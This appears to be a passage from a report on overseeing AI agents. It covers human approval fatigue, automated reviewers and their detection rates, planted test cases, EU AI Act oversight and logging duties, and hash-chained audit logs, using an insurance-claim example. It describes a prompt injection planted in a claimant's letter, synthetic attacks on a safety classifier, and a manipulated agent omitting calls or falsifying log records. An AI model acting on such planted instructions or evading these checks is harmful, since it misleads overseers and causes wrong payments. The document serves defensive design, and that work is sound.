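These results do not contradict the 89 percent in Anthropic's experiment, because the tests measured different things. A reviewer can tell from a command's text that it wipes a disk, but it cannot tell from a file name who may delete the file. The insurer's equivalent of the file example is a payment of 640 euros for someone else's booking. Code should enforce limits on what is allowed where they can be written as comparisons between fields, and an automated reviewer should get the remaining limits in writing.

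### Rules that people set in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to have people decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

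One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those a model had escalated. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Measure | Every action | Model escalates | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the task blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
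| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an action outside the task | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than individual approval, mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 actions outside the task in this group, the "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. The "allow" rules let through only 15.

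The categories partly explain this, because choosing "never" for spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. But both actions that accessed private information were outside the task, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. The experiment cannot explain why people in this group approved more of the actions they saw, because their own rules determined which actions they were shown. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

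The second group's result is weak evidence about automated detection, because the model had escalated all seven actions outside the task, along with three that the task required, so every action that went through had a participant's approval. When a person makes the final decision on every alarm, even a perfect detector can't stop a dangerous action that the person approves.

Yan ran a simulation without real money or data. Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, 88 percent of people in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not requested but few would object to. Recruitment for the rules group continued after random assignment had ended. Without the late recruits, the gap between the rules group and individual approval was 25 points.

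### Practitioners and file damage

Professionals describe the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

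Respondents probably overstated how careful they are, as people tend to do. Of those surveyed, 76.6 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Software that learns from past approvals could give standing permission for actions that a reviewer approved only because they were tired.

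*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information to judge. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40 percent of it was at least partly permanent. People rarely report prompts that worked, so these figures cannot show how often review fails. They do show that closer attention would not always have been enough, because a prompt with only a command may not reveal which files the command will change.

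### A thousand proposals, five of them dangerous

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, five dangerous and 995 harmless. The expected number of dangerous actions a reviewer stops is five times the detection rate, and the expected number of false alarms is 995 times the false-alarm rate. The table uses the rates from the studies above.

| Reviewer and source of the detection rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions stopped |
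|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average in Anthropic's experiment (13.6%) | 0.7 | 4.3 | up to 30 |
| Person, early in a session (17%) | 0.9 | 4.2 | up to 30 |
| Person, after 50 prompts (5%) | 0.3 | 4.8 | up to 30 |
| Person deciding on each action in Yan's experiment (59.6%) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 59 |
| Auto mode, planted commands (89%) | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases (83%) | 4.2 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Claude Code's reviewer, scope not stated (46%) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 364 |
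| Claude Code's reviewer, scope stated (92%) | 4.6 | 0.4 | 20 |

Some rows combine rates from different tests. Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and its 89 percent was measured on a later version. No false-alarm rate is available for the testers, so the table uses a rough ceiling of 3 percent, the share of prompts that people reject in ordinary use. The studies by Yan and by Yang and colleagues each measured both rates on the same tasks, but their forbidden actions were mostly less extreme than Anthropic's planted commands.

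An average detection rate also doesn't show how likely a reviewer is to miss every dangerous action. If each detection is independent, a person who catches 13.6 percent of dangerous actions has a 48 percent chance of stopping none of the five. Even at 89 percent, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one gets through. An automated reviewer's errors may not be independent, because the same model can make the same mistake on every similar case.

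The detection rate also changes which payments are worth reviewing. The insurer's threshold of 600 euros assumed that reviewers catch half of the errors. If they catch 13.6 percent, the threshold rises to about 2,200 euros, and at 5 percent it rises to 6,000, more than the policy ever pays. At those rates, having a tired claims handler approve the hotel payment would cost more than it saved.

Claims handlers may do much better than the testers, but the insurer cannot assume this and has to measure it.

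### Designs that improve review

**Fewer and larger decisions.** The gap between plans and single prompts in Claude Code suggests that people engage more with a decision about a whole piece of work, but they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Zhong and colleagues provide a more direct test with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them together. On 112 routine tasks with YoloFS, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user interactions, compared with 0.9 without it, and its success rate was nearly the same (99 and 98 percent).

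The insurer can apply this by having the handler decide once on the complete claim, after code has finished its checks, instead of approving each document request and calculation.

YoloFS also reports which files a command actually changed. In 11 tasks where a routine command had a destructive side effect, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. The agent accepted the changes in the other three, but they stayed in a temporary area where a user could still reject them.

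Seeing an action's effects helps people too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on an agent's proposals, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only totals, but the attached file contained individual invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

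| Display | Unsafe proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

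Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step added no facts, and its benefit is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point improvement, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The better displays took about twice as long to read as the short description, which is practical for an insurer making one decision per claim but not dozens. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe proposal may do worse than these volunteers, for whom half the proposals were unsafe.

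For the hotel claim, a single statement could be "This pays 640 euros to the traveller's own account for four unused nights, and the insurer cannot recall it." Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone.

**Planted test cases.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer notices them. Ordinary work can't be used to measure the catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. The insurer could insert claims with a wrong amount or an overlooked exclusion, and configure the payment component to reject them even if someone approves them. If handlers catch 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with an uncertainty range of roughly 67 to 89 percent. Comparing results by time of day and by the number of decisions a handler has already made would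 show when fatigue sets in.

The paper also recommends moving reviewers between tasks, assigning people with the expertise to judge the output, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. The last condition would rule out a handler with a daily quota of closed claims.

Several agent products combine automated review with human review of high-stakes actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

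### Whether automated review should replace human approval

The best argument for replacing human approval with a classifier is that human approval often provides little control in practice. People who face hundreds of prompts approve nearly all of them or turn them off, while fatigue does not affect a classifier. Data from real use also gives replacement some support. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, the sample covered only accounts that agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode alone.

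Automated reviewers can also improve quickly once someone finds their weaknesses. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On a set Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

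The case against replacing human reviewers depends on how thorough they are. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. A person may also know facts that are missing from the request, such as who owns a file or that a hotel has closed, and Yang and colleagues found that automated reviewers do badly without them. Another objection is accountability, because the insurer has to justify a refusal or a payment to the traveller, and a classifier's verdict does not explain the decision.

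For frequent actions that the insurer can undo, such as saving a draft assessment, the evidence favours automated checks without an approval prompt. The evidence for doing the same with payments is weaker, because none of these studies tested claims handlers and the insurer's own code already stops the crude errors that a classifier catches best. A sensible arrangement is to run the automated review first, let it block but never release a payment, and give the handler fewer claims with more time for each. If tests with planted cases show that handlers catch little more than the automated checks do, the insurer should redesign the handlers' review or stop counting it as a safeguard.

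### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law also limits how far some organisations can remove people. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
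- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

The measures required by Article 14 must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article's only fixed requirement for human approval applies to remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

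An approval gate where people approve 97 percent of requests without reading them would satisfy the AI Act's wording about overriding an output, but it would hardly meet the requirement of effective oversight. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the duty on automation bias is also hard to enforce, and the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. The experiments support that criticism, since the display and the number of earlier prompts greatly affected what people approved.

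Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 EU amendment sets the date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

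Article 14 probably does not apply to the hotel claim, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not list handling travel claims. An insurer that reused the pipeline to set health-insurance premiums would have to comply with Article 14.

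## Recording what happened so that it can be checked

Some wrong payments will get past both the checks and the reviewers, so the insurer needs to be able to find out afterwards what happened. Suppose an auditor finds that the traveller received 5,000 euros for the hotel instead of 640. The model may have followed the instruction in the letter, a program may have changed the amount after the approval, a handler may have approved the wrong figure, or the payment may have been sent without approval. The audit log should let the auditor tell these cases apart, even if someone has since tried to alter the log.

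### What an investigator needs to know

| Question | What the log records for the hotel claim |
|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The identifier and hash of each document or extract, and the version of the prompt template |
| Which model and settings ran? | The provider's exact version name, the schema version, the token limit and the setting for randomness |
| What did the model propose? | Every response as it arrived, including those that code rejected |
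| Which checks passed? | Each rule's version, the values it compared and the result |
| Who approved what, on which evidence? | The approval record and a hash of the screen the handler saw |
| What took effect? | The payment order and the bank's reference number |

Rejected responses belong in the log because a valid retry can hide an earlier misreading.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that also records the decisions people make about the system itself. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates it used and who had authorised any emergency fixes, but this information is spread over configuration files, tickets and emails. The log therefore has separate events for approvals,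 waivers of a standard control and formal statements, such as one about a dataset's licence. Each event records the person responsible, the reason and the scope.

Waivers matter for the hotel claim too. If a manager had switched off the arithmetic rule for a day because it kept stopping invoices that included a tourist tax, the payment's own records would contain no failed check.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The insurer could also record when the approval screen opened, which documents the handler looked at and when they decided. An approval after three seconds might suggest to an auditor that the handler had not reviewed the documents properly. Managers could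 also use these records to measure how fast each employee works, and Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of staff.

### A record of the payment

The log consists of many small records, one for each event. This is the one for the transfer, with its hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "event_id": "ev-000318",
  "run_id": "run-7c20",
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:06:03Z",
  "actor": "payment-component",
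  "event_type": "payment_executed",
  "details": {
    "claim": "20417",
    "approval_id": "e52b90c4",
    "payload_hash": "3fa9c1d7",
    "amount_cents": 64000,
    "payee": "ACCT-7F3A",
    "payee_version": 1,
    "bank_reference": "B-5519073"
  },
  "prev_hash": "71d0e9b2",
  "curr_hash": "e4a8306f"
}
```

| Field | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Event number | Identifies this record |
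| Run number | Finds every other record from the same assessment |
| Time | Puts the events in order |
| Actor | Names the component or person that acted |
| Event type | Separates a transfer from a proposal, a check or an approval |
| Claim number | Finds earlier and later assessments of the same claim |
| Approval number and payload hash | Show whether the handler approved exactly this payment |
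| Amount, payee and payee version | State what the component sent to the bank |
| Bank reference | Leads to the bank's own record of the transfer |
| Previous and current hash | Reveal later changes to the log |

Code creates the run number before the first model call and passes it to every component, so the auditor can retrieve the proposal, the checks, the approval and the transfer with one search. The claim number alone would not be enough, because a claim may go through several assessments. Ojewale and colleagues propose a core record format with identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, but no separate field for a single request. Their design mainly traces how a system changed over its lifetime, so a pipeline that makes payments has to add such a field.

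### What influenced the decision and what supports it

A complete list of events doesn't show whether a decision was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes execution provenance, which records what ran and which data influenced what, from evidence tracing, which records the material that supports or contradicts each claim, decision or action. The two records can differ because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

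The planted instruction in the letter would appear only in the execution record. If the model proposed 5,000 euros and cited the invoice and the policy, its evidence pointers would not lead to the instruction. The execution record would show that a model call had read the letter and that the call's output had reached the assessment. The insurer therefore has to log all the inputs of each call as well as the passages the model cited.

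Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one event caused another. Neither record, then, proves that the letter caused the wrong amount. To test whether it did, the auditor would have to rerun the assessment without the letter.

### Linking records with hashes

An ordinary log file is weak evidence, because anyone who can edit the file can change an amount. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The hash of each record covers both its content and the previous record's hash:

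h(i) = SHA-256(e(i) ‖ h(i−1))

Here e(i) is record i in a fixed format, without its own hash, and ‖ means concatenation. The first record has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" instead.

A much simpler function shows how the check works. It multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds the amount in the record and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 1. After the payment, someone changes the approved amount from 640 to 460 euros, so that the insurer appears to have paid more than the handler approved.

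| Record | Amount | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | 640 | 657 | 657 |
| 2. Approval | 640, changed to 460 | 809 | 629 |
| 3. Payment | 640 | 393 | 333 |

For the second record, the original calculation was 17 × 657 + 640 = 11,809, which gives a hash of 809. With 460 in place of 640, the total is 11,629 and the hash is 629. A program that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch at record 2. If the editor also replaces the stored 809 with 629, the program finds a mismatch at record 3, which still lists 809 as the previous hash.

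The simple function would be useless in practice because an approval for 1,640 euros also gives 809. A real chain therefore needs a function such as SHA-256.

### What the chain alone misses

Recomputing the chain reveals records missing from the beginning or middle of the log, but not from the end. If someone deletes the third and last record, the remaining hashes are 657 and 809, and both are correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing the chain shows whether anyone has truncated the log, but it does not in this case.

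Someone who controls the whole file can change the approval to 460 euros and then recompute every later hash. The new chain of 657, 629 and 333 is also internally consistent.

An outside copy of the latest hash reveals both kinds of tampering. After the payment, the insurer sends the number of records and the last hash, here 3 and 393, to a timestamping service or an auditor whose systems the insurer's administrators cannot change. The shortened log has two records instead of three, and the third hash of the rewritten log is 333 instead of 393. The copy proves that the log has changed but cannot restore it, so the insurer also needs backups.

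Records written since the last outside copy have no such protection. If the insurer sends a copy every hour, an attacker has up to an hour to rewrite the newest records. For payments, the insurer can close most of this gap by having the payment component send money only after the outside service has confirmed the hash of the approval. The record of the transfer comes later and needs another outside copy.

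No hash can reveal a payment that never entered the log, so the insurer has to compare the log with a source that the pipeline does not write. Each day, code can match every transfer on the bank statement with one payment record, and the insurer can investigate any transfers left over. A model call that only read a file does not appear on the bank statement, so the database should record its own queries instead of relying on the agent to report them.

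These measures also depend on which process writes the log. If the agent's process writes it, a manipulated agent can omit a call or record an approval that was never given, and the chain will preserve the false entry. A separate logging service should therefore accept new records, add the time and the hashes, and provide no function for editing or deleting records. Each component signs what it sends, so that the pipeline cannot submit a record in the payment component's name. Using a single service also prevents two components from adding records after the same predecessor, which would split the chain. If the service is unavailable, the pipeline holds the payment until the service returns.

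### What researchers have built and measured

Ojewale and colleagues divide their architecture into three layers. The first captures events from training software, deployment tools and people, the second stores them in a chain, and the third lets auditors search and verify them. They also wrote a small open-source Python library that covers part of this design:

- Add-ons for common training and web-service software record events automatically.
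- A command-line tool lets staff enter approvals, waivers and formal statements into the same log.
- Each event becomes one line in a text file, linked to the previous line by SHA-256.
- A verification function recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

The library shows that such a log takes little code. Ojewale and colleagues call the effort of adding it modest, but they did not measure its speed or storage needs, or test whether it helps investigators find the cause of a failure.

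Other evidence is also thin. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that few reported tamper-evident records. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tested the complete chain from sources and tool calls to the final answer. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting points and had no independent second coder, so they may have missed relevant systems. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and concluded that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring them. The case for a hash chain is mathematical, but nobody has shown how much a complete audit log improves real investigations.

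### Replaying the record and running the model again

One way for an auditor to repeat the hotel assessment is to replay it, running the model's stored response through the recorded versions of the rules with the recorded values from the claim file. This needs no model call. Ordinary code gives the same result each time, so the replay shows whether the checks should have let the payment through. If the log recorded only that the rules had passed, and not the values they compared, the auditor would have to use today's claim record, which may include a later refund.

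Running the model again is a new experiment. The result may differ for several reasons:

- The software may pick tokens at random. In Jing's study of approval decisions, repeated runs differed even at settings meant to prevent this.
- The provider may have changed the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update weights, safety layers and system prompts after release.
- The insurer may have changed its prompt template or the documents that the pipeline retrieves.
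- The provider may have withdrawn the old version altogether.

A correct answer in the new run is therefore weak evidence that the old answer was correct. If the model makes a particular mistake in 2 percent of runs, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 50 new runs will contain it. A reviewer can establish what the model proposed on 4 December only from the stored response.

New runs are still useful for estimating how often the current system makes the mistake, and for testing causes by removing one document at a time. The auditor has to disconnect the payment component first, or a new run could pay the claim again.

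### Keeping the log from becoming a second claim file

A replay needs the model's output, and a new run needs its full input. But a log with every prompt would contain the traveller's letter and, from the local model that reads the doctor's note, the diagnosis. Data that the insurer had carefully kept from the assessing model would then be available to anyone who could read the log. There are four ways to limit this:

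| Method | What an investigator can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Read the remaining text | The missing words may be the cause, and a detector may overlook sensitive ones |
| Hash instead of text | Confirm that a document kept elsewhere is the one the model received | Nobody can recover the text from the hash |
| Encrypted text with a deletable key | Read everything until the key is gone | A forgotten copy of the key makes the deletion ineffective |
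| Restricted access | Read everything, with permission | The sensitive data still exist, and a break-in exposes them |

A plain hash can also reveal a short value. There are only about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, so a program can hash all of them and find the match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Deletion creates another difficulty, because removing a record from the chain looks like tampering. Deletable keys avoid this:

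1. A key service creates a separate key for each claim.
2. The logging service encrypts the prompts and responses with that key and stores them outside the chain.
3. The chain receives only a hash of the encrypted text.
4. When the retention period ends, the key service deletes the key and all its backups.

Nobody can then read the text, but the chain remains valid because none of its records have changed. The claim number and the times are still readable and may still be personal data, so the chain needs its own retention limit.

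Ojewale and colleagues combine three of the methods. In their design, the shared log contains hashes, redacted summaries and references to fuller logs, which have stricter access rules. Their library records hashes of requests and responses and can add a short preview. They leave encryption of the log to whoever deploys the library. They also suggest logging every export of records for an investigation.

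For the hotel claim, the insurer can encrypt the letter and the model's responses under the claim's key. It can keep the doctor's note in the claim file and log only a keyed hash of it, along with the yes-or-no answer. An auditor with permission to read the note can then use the hash to confirm that it is the same document. This works only if the insurer keeps the note for as long as it may need to explain the payment.

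### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require logs only for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after its release, and monitoring its use by the organisations that deploy it.

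The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention hash chains or full prompts.

The other two articles determine who keeps the logs. Article 19, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system, or have one developed, and sell it or put it into service under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the matching duty for deployers, the organisations that use the system. An insurer that built and used its own high-risk system would be both a provider and a deployer.

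Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial services law keep the logs with the documentation that law requires, so that law probably determines how long they keep the logs too.

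None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without rewording the three articles. Like the rules on human oversight, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, with the same exemption for most systems already in use.

For AI in products, the regulation also allows the Commission to limit Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

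The hotel claim is probably outside all three articles, as it is outside Article 14. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm William Fry, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, exclude systems used solely for claims management from the high-risk uses in insurance. The final version could differ.

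The insurer therefore has to set its own retention period for the hotel claim. Six months would be too short if the traveller can dispute the payment for longer. Keeping every prompt indefinitely would be hard to justify under the GDPR, which still applies to personal data in the logs.
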